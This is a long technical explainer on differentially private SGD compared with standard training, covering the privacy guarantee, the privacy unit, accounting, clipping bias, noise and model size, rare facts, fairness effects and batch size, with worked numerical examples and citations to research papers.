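# Differentially private SGD compared with standard training: accuracy, compute cost and scaling laws

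## Ordinary training, differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model on sensitive data while placing a mathematical bound on how much the finished model can reveal about any one record. It changes standard training by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise. Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and it is still the most widely used method of its kind, according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025). Because of these changes, a privately trained model is usually less accurate than an ordinary one and takes more computation to train.

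### Ordinary training

A neural network is a function with M adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from random values and improves them a little at a time. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually appears in the text. The gradient of the loss is a list of M numbers, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter a short way against its gradient therefore lowers the loss.

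Computing the gradient over all N training examples before each update would be far too slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of B examples. Each update, called a step, averages the batch's gradients, multiplies the average by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. A run consists of T steps. An epoch is one pass over the data, or N/B steps. With a million examples and batches of 5,000, an epoch takes 200 steps.

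Each training step adjusts the parameters to make the examples in its batch more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general knowledge about the data, but some of it is specific to single examples. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a storage capacity of 3.5 to 4 bits per parameter in GPT-style models, or about 440 to 500 megabytes for a one-billion-parameter model. The paper also predicts that most modern language models have trained on too much data for an attacker to tell reliably whether an average example was in the training set, a test called membership inference.

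Average rates of memorisation can understate the risk to someone whose record is unusual or whose text appears many times in the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models, and in a few cases entire books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It mostly tested books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily. The paper shows that extraction is possible but did not measure how often it would succeed on a book picked at random.

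### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same procedure, one with a given record in the data and one without it. Let A be a randomised training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

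An outcome here is a trained model, and O can be any set of models, such as all those that complete a certain sentence with a certain person's telephone number. D and D′ can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) explain that any harm that follows from the analysis could also have followed if the person had stayed out of the data (final version: Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guarantee does not cover what a model learns about someone from other people's records.

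The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. The factor e^ε grows quickly with ε. The figures below are calculated from the formula, ignoring δ. The last column assumes an attacker who knows every other record and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this one was in the data.

| ε | Factor e^ε | An outcome with probability 1 in 10,000 without the record can rise to | The attacker's certainty can rise from 50% to |
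|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 10,000 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,981 in 10,000 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 the attacker learns something but remains in real doubt. At ε = 8 the formula on its own rules out very little. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, nevertheless calls any ε up to 10 reasonable for machine learning. It describes the formal guarantee as strong for ε up to 1 and as weak or absent above 10. The guide concedes that the factor of 22,026 allowed by ε = 10 might look dubious, but defends the limit because complex models tend to lose too much accuracy at smaller values, and because the bound describes a worst case that known attacks on finished models do not come close to reaching.

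The δ term is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each of a dataset's N records outright with probability δ, exposing about δ·N records in total. Practitioners therefore keep δ well below 1/N. When DP-SGD's guarantee at one ε does not hold, a looser guarantee at a larger ε still does, so DP-SGD does not fail this abruptly.

### The privacy unit

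The definition protects one record but does not specify what a record is, so whoever trains the model has to decide. This choice of privacy unit determines what the guarantee protects. For a collection of independent images, the natural unit is one image. For text, the choice is much less obvious. Training software cuts a corpus into sequences of S tokens, and DP-SGD in its basic form protects one sequence. At the same ε and δ, a guarantee for 128 tokens therefore covers more of a person's writing than a guarantee for 32 tokens.

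Comparing ε values can mislead when the privacy units differ. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss two language models, one with ε = 5.36 and a unit of 128 tokens, the other with ε = 6.06 and a unit of 626 tokens. The first has a slightly lower ε, but its guarantee covers a much shorter span of text.

If each example has (ε, δ) protection, a person who contributes k examples gets a weaker guarantee of (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). Ponomareva and colleagues give a case with at most 20 examples per user, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, where the guarantee for the whole user becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 is practically no guarantee, so systems that need to protect people treat all of one user's data as a single unit from the start. Duplicates also weaken the guarantee, and a passage that appears five times in the corpus gets the protection of k = 5.

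Comparisons between papers also depend on how each one defines neighbouring datasets. Some define them by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong at the same ε.

### DP-SGD, line by line

One step of DP-SGD goes as follows, where C is the clipping norm (the maximum length a single example's gradient may have) and σ is the noise multiplier.

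1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N examples independently with probability q = B/N. The batch size varies from step to step and averages B.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the batch average, which hardware computes faster.
3. Clip each of these per-example gradients. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds C, scale it down to length C and keep its direction. Otherwise leave it alone.
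4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add to each of the M entries of the sum an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ·C.
6. Divide the result by B.
7. Move the parameters against this noisy average, times the learning rate.

Without clipping, one example's gradient could be arbitrarily large, so no fixed amount of noise would be guaranteed to hide it. Clipping each gradient to length at most C ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σ·C, which is σ times this maximum change, so the privacy calculation depends on σ but not on C.

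Some papers use σ for the full standard deviation of the noise, including the clipping norm C. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets C to 1 and uses σ/B, the standard deviation of the noise after averaging.

The privacy loss of a step is fixed once the noise is added. Differential privacy is invariant to post-processing, which means that no later computation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Step 7 can therefore use any update rule with the same guarantee, including Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. McKenna and colleagues used Adam with noisy gradients, called DP-Adam, for all their runs.

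For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the batch size is B = 2, and C = σ = 1. The two gradients are (3, 4), of length 5, and (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | (3.3, 4.4) | (1.65, 2.2) |
| Clipped gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.45, 0.6) |
| Noise per coordinate (standard deviation) | | | 1 | 0.5 |

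Ordinary SGD would move along (1.65, 2.2). DP-SGD moves along (0.45, 0.6) plus noise with standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. If the noise added to the sum is (−0.8, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.1, 1.7) and the noisy mean is (0.05, 0.85), so the first coordinate is almost zero. About 18% of the time, the noise would flip that coordinate's sign and push the parameter the wrong way.

Removing the first example changes the clipped sum from (0.9, 1.2) to (0.3, 0.4), a difference of length 1, or one standard deviation of the noise. Someone who saw only the noisy sum could not say with much confidence whether the example had been included. Without clipping, the difference would have had length 5 and stood out clearly.

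Real training uses batches far larger than two, because the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to B.

### Adding up the privacy cost

Each noisy step leaks a little information about the training data, and training takes thousands of steps. Privacy accounting calculates the total (ε, δ) for the whole run from σ, q and T. The crudest method adds up the ε and δ of every step. This is valid but very pessimistic, because the random privacy losses of separate steps partly cancel. In a better analysis, ε grows roughly with the square root of T. Much of the original DP-SGD paper's success came from such an analysis, the moments accountant, and later methods have tightened the bound further.

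Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million training examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. An older type of accountant, based on a related definition called Rényi differential privacy, gives ε = 1.2 after one epoch and 4.95 after 100. A newer one, which tracks the full probability distribution of the privacy loss, gives 0.59 and 4.62 for the same model and noise. Adding up 0.59 for each of the 100 epochs would give ε = 59.

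Random batches account for much of the saving. In this example q is 0.005, so each record is left out of about 199 steps in 200, and an observer does not know which steps used it. If ε is small, a step that is (ε, δ)-private for the examples in its batch is roughly (qε, qδ)-private for the whole dataset. More precisely, ε falls to about q(e^ε − 1), so the benefit shrinks when each step has too little noise.

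This privacy benefit depends on truly random sampling, but many training systems instead shuffle the data and go through it in order, which is more efficient. Shuffling also helps privacy, but its proven guarantees are weaker. Many researchers have shuffled their data but reported the ε for random sampling, a practice that Ponomareva and colleagues trace to the 2016 experiments of Abadi and colleagues.

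In practice, people first decide on ε and δ, then choose B and T, and use software to find the smallest σ that meets the privacy target.

### Scaling laws and the three budgets

Nobody can afford to try out many settings on a model that costs millions to train. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many smaller runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one from its size and the amount of training. Compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training requires, enters through a standard approximation:

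FLOPs ≈ 6 · M · B · S · T

B·S·T is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

The best-known scaling law without privacy comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and one of their three methods fitted the final loss L with

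L = E + a/M^α + b/(B·S·T)^β

where E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third is the penalty for short training. At fixed compute, a larger M means fewer tokens, so one penalty falls as the other rises. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows where a rule of thumb comes from: when α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale, and with α near 0.35 and b about 2.85 times a, it is 20.

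Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a one-billion-parameter model should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens. They tested their estimates with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter still roughly describes how to reach a given loss with the least training compute, although the exact number depends on the fit. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a more careful refit of the original runs, and solving its formula for the best allocation gives about 23 tokens per parameter at one billion parameters and 18 at 70 billion. Better data also lowers the best ratio, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Developers now deliberately train small models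 far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because the compute saved when running them outweighs the extra training, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Private training does not fit this framework as it stands. Hoffmann and colleagues trained for less than one full pass over their data, so more training meant more text. A private run often passes many times over a fixed set of sensitive records, and every pass adds to ε. The division of tokens between batch size B and number of steps T also matters much more in private training, because batch size determines how much noise is left in each update. Without privacy, a few large batches have roughly the same effect as many small ones, up to a certain batch size.

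McKenna and colleagues describe a private run by three budgets. The privacy budget is ε at a fixed δ. The data budget is N, the number of privacy units in the training set, with each unit counted once even if the run reuses it. The compute budget is the total number of FLOPs. Given all three, a developer can choose any M, B and T that keep 6·M·B·T·S within the compute budget, and the accounting software calculates the noise required.

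## Why private training loses accuracy

Privately trained models lose accuracy for three reasons. Clipping distorts the gradient, so training moves toward a slightly wrong solution. The added noise makes every step less accurate, and the total noise grows with the number of parameters. Finally, the privacy guarantee limits what any private method can learn from a record that resembles no other.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

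Researchers usually measure the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The cleanest comparison is training from scratch, which starts from random parameters and uses no public data. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) question whether photographs of everyday objects resemble the medical images for which people need privacy. They still recommend the test because it shows how much less accurate private training is than ordinary training.

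Without privacy, a wide residual network (a standard image-recognition design) labels more than 95% of the test photographs correctly. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) set the reference point for private training. Its best network reached 81.4% at ε = 8, making more than 3.7 times as many mistakes as the non-private network.

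Later work has mostly helped at smaller ε. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) first trained the network on synthetic images that contain nobody's data, and raised the best accuracy at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3%. *FIBER* (Dm, Do and colleagues, 2026) smoothed the noise across steps and got the best recent result at ε = 4, using a network of only five layers. It tuned each optimiser with 100 trials, and its privacy accounting covers one training run but not the search. At ε = 8, the 2022 figure from De and colleagues is still well above that of *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025), which used a much smaller network.

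| Source | Network | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | Wide residual, up to 40 layers | 56.8% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* | Wide residual, 16 layers | 72.3% | – | – |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues | Wide residual, 16 layers | – | 62.2% | 71.4% |
| Dm and colleagues | Convolutional, 5 layers | 70.8% | 75.4% | – |

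These rows differ in architecture, compute and privacy accounting method, but *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) compares private and non-private training within a single experiment. Non-private training reached 84.05% accuracy, while DP-SGD reached 62.17% at ε = 5 and 64% at ε = 8, a loss of 20 to 22 percentage points.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for DP-SGD, because the method protects the photographs but treats their labels as public, while DP-SGD protects both. The method also adds its noise to the network's output probabilities. The parameter update depends on the photograph through the inner layers too, so the privacy guarantee needs a proof that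 covers both routes.

### Clipping bias

Clipping bias is the difference between the average clipped gradient and the average original gradient. Noise partly cancels over many steps, but clipping bias tends to point the same way each time, so more steps do not remove it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and three data points: 0, 0 and 10. The loss on a point x is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x. Ordinary training stops where the three gradients add up to zero, which is at the mean, θ = 3.33. If each gradient is clipped to a length of at most 1, then for any θ between 0 and 1, each of the two zeros contributes a gradient of θ, and the 10 contributes −1 instead of θ − 10. Training now stops where 2θ − 1 = 0, at θ = 0.5, because clipping has cut the gradient from the point at 10 to about a tenth of its size.

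Raising C reduces the bias but adds noise. In this example, the clipped answer is C/2 until C reaches 6.67. From then on, clipping affects no point at the optimum. The figures below come from solving the example for four values of C, with σ = 1 and all three points in the batch.

| Clipping norm C | Where training stops without noise | Distance from 3.33 | Noise in each averaged gradient (standard deviation) |
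|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |

A lower learning rate would reduce the effect of the noise in the last two rows, but training would then need more steps, and each step uses some of the privacy budget.

Chen, Wu and Hong (2020) proved in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* that the harm from clipping depends on how far the gradients are from a symmetric distribution. For example, clipping at 1 doesn't change the estimated mean of 0, 5 and 10, because the clipped gradients from 0 and 10 cancel at 5. The paper also found that gradients during private training were often close enough to symmetric for DP-SGD to make progress. However, misclassified examples largely determine the direction of the average gradient, as Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) point out in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*.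 Those examples tend to have the longest gradients, so clipping shrinks the gradients from which the model has most to learn.

Two remedies deal with different parts of the problem. Normalised clipping makes C easier to choose. Once C is smaller than nearly every gradient, lowering it further shrinks the signal and the noise together, and a higher learning rate undoes the change. Normalised clipping therefore rescales every gradient, long or short, to about the same length, which leaves one setting fewer to tune. It does not remove the bias and can make it worse. In the example all three points would pull equally hard, the two zeros would win, and the answer would fall to the median, 0. (Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.01, the answer is 0.01.)

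Error feedback aims to remove the bias from clipping. The optimiser keeps a running total of everything that clipping has removed and adds part of it back at later steps. In the example, the clipped gradients at θ = 3.33 are 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3. The running total settles at −1/3 and cancels this average, so training stops at the correct answer. The running total contains unprotected information about the data, so the optimiser must clip it too and add somewhat more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

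Béthune and colleagues avoid clipping by constraining the network so that no example's gradient can exceed a known length. They show that if each layer can stretch its input by more than a factor of 1, the bound on the gradient grows exponentially with depth, and the noise grows with it. If each layer shrinks its input, the gradient vanishes and the network hardly trains. They therefore aim for layers that preserve length, which restricts the functions the network can represent.

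Some evidence suggests that clipping bias is the smaller part of the problem in practice. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes that most improved its private models. The list includes careful tuning of the noise level σ and explicitly excludes tuning of the clipping threshold C. A more direct test, which kept the clipping and removed the noise, appears below in the discussion of rare facts.

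### Noise and model size

The noise left in each of the M entries of the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B. The length of the whole noise vector is about √M times as large:

length of the noise ≈ σ·C·√M / B

The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C, however many parameters the model has. With a noise multiplier of σ = 1 and a batch size of B = 5,000, the noise is about 0.2 times as long as this maximum for a model with a million parameters, twice as long for 100 million, and more than six times as long for a billion. The actual average is shorter than the maximum because gradients from different examples partly cancel. According to Berrada and colleagues, this reasoning led privacy researchers to expect that DP-SGD would do worse as models grew.

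Theory gave them good grounds. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved that, for a broad class of problems, no private method can escape a cost that grows with √M. Their lower bound has four conditions:

1. The loss on each record is a convex function of the parameters. It is shaped like a bowl, with no false minima in which training could get stuck.
2. The gradient of each record's loss never exceeds some length G, and the parameters stay inside a region of diameter R.
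3. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private, with δ much smaller than 1/N. It can be any method, including one that uses no gradients.
4. The data are the worst possible for that method.

Under these conditions, there is always some dataset of N records on which the average training loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times G·R·√M/(εN). The bound stops growing once √M reaches εN, because G·R is already the largest possible error. Below that point, the bound is ten times higher for a model with 100 times as many parameters, and ten times as much data brings it back down. Bassily and colleagues also showed that a noisy form of gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of the bound, so it is close to optimal for these problems.

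The proof uses a dataset in which every record is a list of M yes-or-no attributes, all equally important. Finding good parameters then means publishing an accurate average of each attribute. If M is large enough compared with N, the number of records, anyone who sees these averages can work out whether a given person is in the data. A private method therefore has to make the averages less accurate, which makes the parameters less accurate too.

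Neural networks violate the first condition because their losses are not convex. For such losses researchers have upper bounds, which show what a method can guarantee but not whether another could do better. *DiSK* (2024) proves an upper bound for an optimiser that filters the noise. It bounds the average squared length of the gradient, which measures how far training is from a point where it would stop, and is of order √(M·ln(1/δ))/(Nε). The theorem assumes that gradients are bounded, so clipping causes no bias. It also sets the number of steps in proportion to Nε/√M, so with the same N and ε, a model with 100 times as many parameters would stop after a tenth as many steps.

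The fourth condition is the one that critics of the pessimistic view dispute. Real data need not be the worst possible, and the length of the noise may be a poor guide to the harm it does. A short calculation shows why. Let g be the average clipped gradient, η the learning rate, and s = σC/B the noise per coordinate. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a small step, the expected change in the loss is about

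−η·‖g‖² + ½η²·gᵀHg + ½η²·s²·tr(H)

The term −η·‖g‖² is the progress the step makes. The term with gᵀHg is overshoot, which ordinary training has too. The last term is the damage from the noise, and it depends on M only through tr(H), the sum of the curvatures along all M axes. If the loss curves equally in every direction, tr(H) is proportional to M and the pessimistic view is right. If the loss is flat in most directions, noise there moves the parameters without changing what the model does. A million-parameter model with curvature 1 in every direction has a noise term 10,000 times larger than one with curvature 1 in only 100 directions and 0 in the rest.

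*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the error need not grow with M for convex problems whose gradients lie mostly in a few directions. It also reports measurements of large language models during private fine-tuning, where a few directions accounted for most of the gradients' length. The theorem covers only convex problems, and the measured models had already learned from public text, so neither result shows what happens when a large network trains privately from scratch.

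In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) gave an exact analysis of linear regression with roughly as many parameters as records, one pass over the data and no clipping. They proved that the loss follows a predictable curve with three parts: the loss of noiseless training, the fluctuation from random sampling, and the effect of the added noise. As in the calculation above, the noise part depends on a sum over the directions of the data, weighted by curvature. Noise from early steps fades as later steps correct it, fastest in the most curved directions. Lin and colleagues note that earlier bounds often left out the constants, which made it hard to tell whether the bounds were meaningful for problems of realistic size. Their result includes the constants, but linear regression is much simpler than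 a neural network.

Experiments contradict a simple √M rule. Berrada and colleagues privately fine-tuned two networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, after pretraining both on other images. At ε = 8, the network with 947 million parameters reached 88.5% accuracy, and one from the same family with 255 million reached 87%. The larger network did better even though, at the same σ and B, its noise would be almost twice as long. This was a test of fine-tuning, where much of the accuracy comes from pretraining.

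When a network learns from scratch, noise in unneeded coordinates does seem to reduce accuracy. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) tested a method that updates only some of the parameters. On CIFAR-10 it reached 64.41%, 71.05% and 72.82% accuracy at three privacy budgets, against 55.20%, 60.80% and 68.45% for DP-SGD. An older method that leaves out parameters at random came within about 1.5 points of the new method at each budget. These comparisons are loose because the other figures come from papers with different architectures and accounting.

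*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) shows that a better optimiser helps little when the noise is much larger than the signal. It compares three optimisers on a language model trained with batches of 1,024. Without privacy, their losses ranged from 4.10 to 6.94. At ε = 8, all three finished between 6.33 and 6.55. On CIFAR-10, where a batch of 25,000 cut the noise to 0.23 times the clipping norm, the optimisers again differed, by 7.6 percentage points in accuracy.

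Noise also makes Adam less effective. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its usual gradient size, so that parameters with small gradients still move. Hudişteanu and colleagues explain that DP noise adds the same amount to every estimate of the squared gradient. The estimates become similar, so all parameters take steps of similar size and Adam loses the advantage people use it for. In their CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 8, Adam with noisy gradients reached 65.5% accuracy, while DP-SGD reached 71.0%.

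### Rare examples

Better optimisers and larger batches can reduce the harm from clipping and noise, but they cannot remove another loss of accuracy that Vitaly Feldman described in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020).

Feldman observes that natural data have a long tail. A collection of bird photographs contains thousands of robins and many unusual cases, such as a rare species seen from behind, that appear only once or twice each. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs and the world contains 1,000 such rare types, each making up 1 in 10,000 photographs. Together they account for 10% of the photographs the model will be used on. By chance, about 37% of the rare types will be missing from the dataset, 37% will appear once, and 26% will appear more than once.

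When a type appears only once, the model can't learn its label from the other data, so it can only memorise the label of that photograph. A model that does this correctly labels the 63% of rare types that appear at least once in its training data. A model that does not learn from single examples correctly labels only 26%. The difference is 37% of the 10% of examples that belong to rare types, or 3.7 percentage points of overall accuracy.

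Feldman argues that a learner cannot tell useful examples that appear only once from mislabelled photographs and outliers, because an example seen once might represent a type that will come up again or one that never will. If the data has a long tail of rare types, enough of them will come up again that memorising all of these examples is the best policy. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this by training thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data to find which examples a model labels correctly only if it has trained on them. On ImageNet, removing these examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

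Differential privacy limits this kind of learning. If a model would label a photograph correctly with probability p without having trained on it, then training on it can raise the probability to at most e^ε·p + δ. With ten classes and p = 0.1, the limit is about 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the bound exceeds 100% and has no effect, so Feldman's argument is strongest at small ε. It is also weaker when the model can infer a rare example's label from other data, because p is then higher.

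The same formula shows how much a private language model can learn about a fact. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of an invented country, and a model that never saw the answer would guess the right word 1 time in 50,000. If the fact appears in k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε, as it does for a person who contributes k examples. The figures below follow from that rule, with ε = 2 and δ small enough to ignore.

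| Records that contain the fact | Factor e^(2k) | Highest possible chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2,981 | 6% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 44% |
| 6 or more | over 160,000 | no limit |

No private method at ε = 2 can reliably teach a model a fact that appears in only one record. The definition of differential privacy no longer rules this out once the fact appears in six records, but DP-SGD may still fail to teach it. A record takes part in about qT of the T steps and can push the parameters by at most C each time. If all its pushes point the same way, they add up to qTC, while the noise in that direction adds up to about σC√T. The ratio of the two is q√T/σ, which Berrada and colleagues also give as a rough formula for how ε depends on the settings. For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the ratio is only about one half, so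 a single record's total contribution is at most about half a standard deviation of the noise. Several records must push in the same direction before the fact stands out from the noise, and in practice their gradients only partly agree.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how many repetitions it takes for a model to learn a fact. They invented facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on them for 15 epochs. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch. The clipping norm C stayed at 1, and the noise multiplier σ ranged from 0 to 1.

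With clipping but no noise (σ = 0), the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch, so clipping alone did not prevent it from learning rare facts. With σ = 0.1, which gives ε = 1,311 and no meaningful privacy, the model needed to see a fact several times per epoch to learn it (the paper gives both 7 and 30). At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned no facts. A GPT-2 trained from random parameters needed 30 repetitions at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at smaller ε.

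At ε = 13, differential privacy sets no practical limit on learning a fact that appears 60 times per epoch, so the failure comes from DP-SGD's noise and not from the privacy guarantee itself. The exact thresholds may not carry over to real training, because the invented facts came to only 580 sentences per epoch and a model trained on a large corpus also picks up general knowledge that makes new facts easier to store.

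Ramesh and colleagues then moved to real text, fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 articles on science and 124 on AI, all too recent to be in GPT-J's original training data. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. Each fine-tuned model then wrote articles from their titles alone. An automatic method called FactScore split the results into single claims and used another language model to check each claim against the real article.

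| Training | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Non-private fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Non-private fine-tuning added only 4 to 5 points, so even the small drop from non-private to private training removed most of the gain. On the AI articles, private training kept less than a fifth of the gain at ε = 16 and none at ε = 8. On the science articles, it kept a little over a third at both values of ε. The differences between private and non-private models were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles.

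Human raters agreed with the automatic judge on the overall direction of the effect. Five graduate students checked claims from 30 pairs of AI articles. In the half where the automatic scores were higher, they judged 51% of the non-private model's claims true, compared with 43% of the private model's. The share of claims supported by the source article fell from 54% to 32%. Raters and the automatic judge often disagreed about individual claims, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

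The private models often wrote false claims in place of facts they had failed to learn, and they often repeated the same ones. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to private training spreading probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, did not reveal the problem. On many science topics, the private model had better perplexity than the non-private one but got more facts wrong. GPT-J retained almost all the facts it had learned before fine-tuning, so the harm was mainly to new knowledge. The study also found a wider gap for VaultGemma, a model that Google trained privately from the start.

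### Who bears the loss

Groups of people can be rare in the data too. If a group makes up a fraction p of the data, its members together can add at most about p·C to the average gradient, while the noise stays the same. Clipping can add to the disadvantage, because a model tends to make larger errors on groups it has seen less often. Those errors produce longer gradients, which clipping shortens most.

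*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that training image and text-sentiment classifiers with DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for classes and groups with few examples. A model that classified gender from photographs of faces was less accurate for black faces than for white faces even with standard training, and DP-SGD widened the gap.

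Berrada and colleagues dispute that this loss of accuracy is inevitable. They took a network pretrained on 14 million public images and privately fine-tuned it on chest X-rays at ε = 8. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. On the CheXpert dataset, the network's AUC was 89.24% with privacy and 89.97% without it. On MIMIC-CXR, a similar dataset, it was 79.53% with privacy and 81.14% without it.

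They then compared AUC across groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race. On average, the private models had the same gaps between groups as the non-private ones, regardless of group size. Results varied more for small groups, where the private models were sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The two findings are compatible. In the X-ray experiments, private training lowered overall AUC by less than two points, so there was little loss to distribute unequally between groups. The network had also learned general visual features from public images, so it depended less on learning from a small group's own X-rays. The results of Bagdasaryan and colleagues are more relevant to a network that trains privately from scratch and loses 10 or 20 points.

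## The noise-to-batch ratio and the need for large batches

Batch size has more effect than any other setting on how much accuracy a private training run loses to the noise. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* found this for both an image classifier and a small language model. At ε = 8, the best batch was 15 to 300 times larger than in ordinary training.

Privacy accounting uses the noise multiplier σ, but learning depends on the noise-to-batch ratio σ/B, because DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size B. A run with σ = 1 and B = 1,000 adds as much noise to each update as a run with σ = 4 and B = 4,000. The run with σ = 4 has the smaller ε, but each of its steps takes four times as much computation.

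### Why small batches work without privacy

In ordinary training, the randomness in an update comes from the choice of examples in the batch. The average of B random gradients differs from the average over the whole dataset by about s/√B, where s is the typical distance between one example's gradient and the dataset average. Two steps on batches of 500 examples end in nearly the same place as one step on all 1,000 with twice the learning rate, because errors average out across steps as they do within a batch. Developers can therefore pick whatever batch size suits their hardware.

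This exchange stops working at the critical batch size, B ≈ (s/‖g‖)², where the sampling error is roughly as large as the average gradient g. Beyond that point the average is already accurate, so extra examples add little. If single gradients typically differ from the average by s = C, and the average has length 0.1C, the critical batch size is about 100.

DP-SGD adds noise once per step, however many examples the step uses. If a developer splits a batch of 10,000 into ten batches of 1,000 and keeps σ the same, the ten small steps use the same examples as the large one but add noise ten times. The sum of ten independent noise vectors is about 3.2 times as long as a single one. The developer can lower σ to compensate, because each record now has a smaller chance of taking part in any given step, but the privacy guarantee weakens sharply if σ falls too far.

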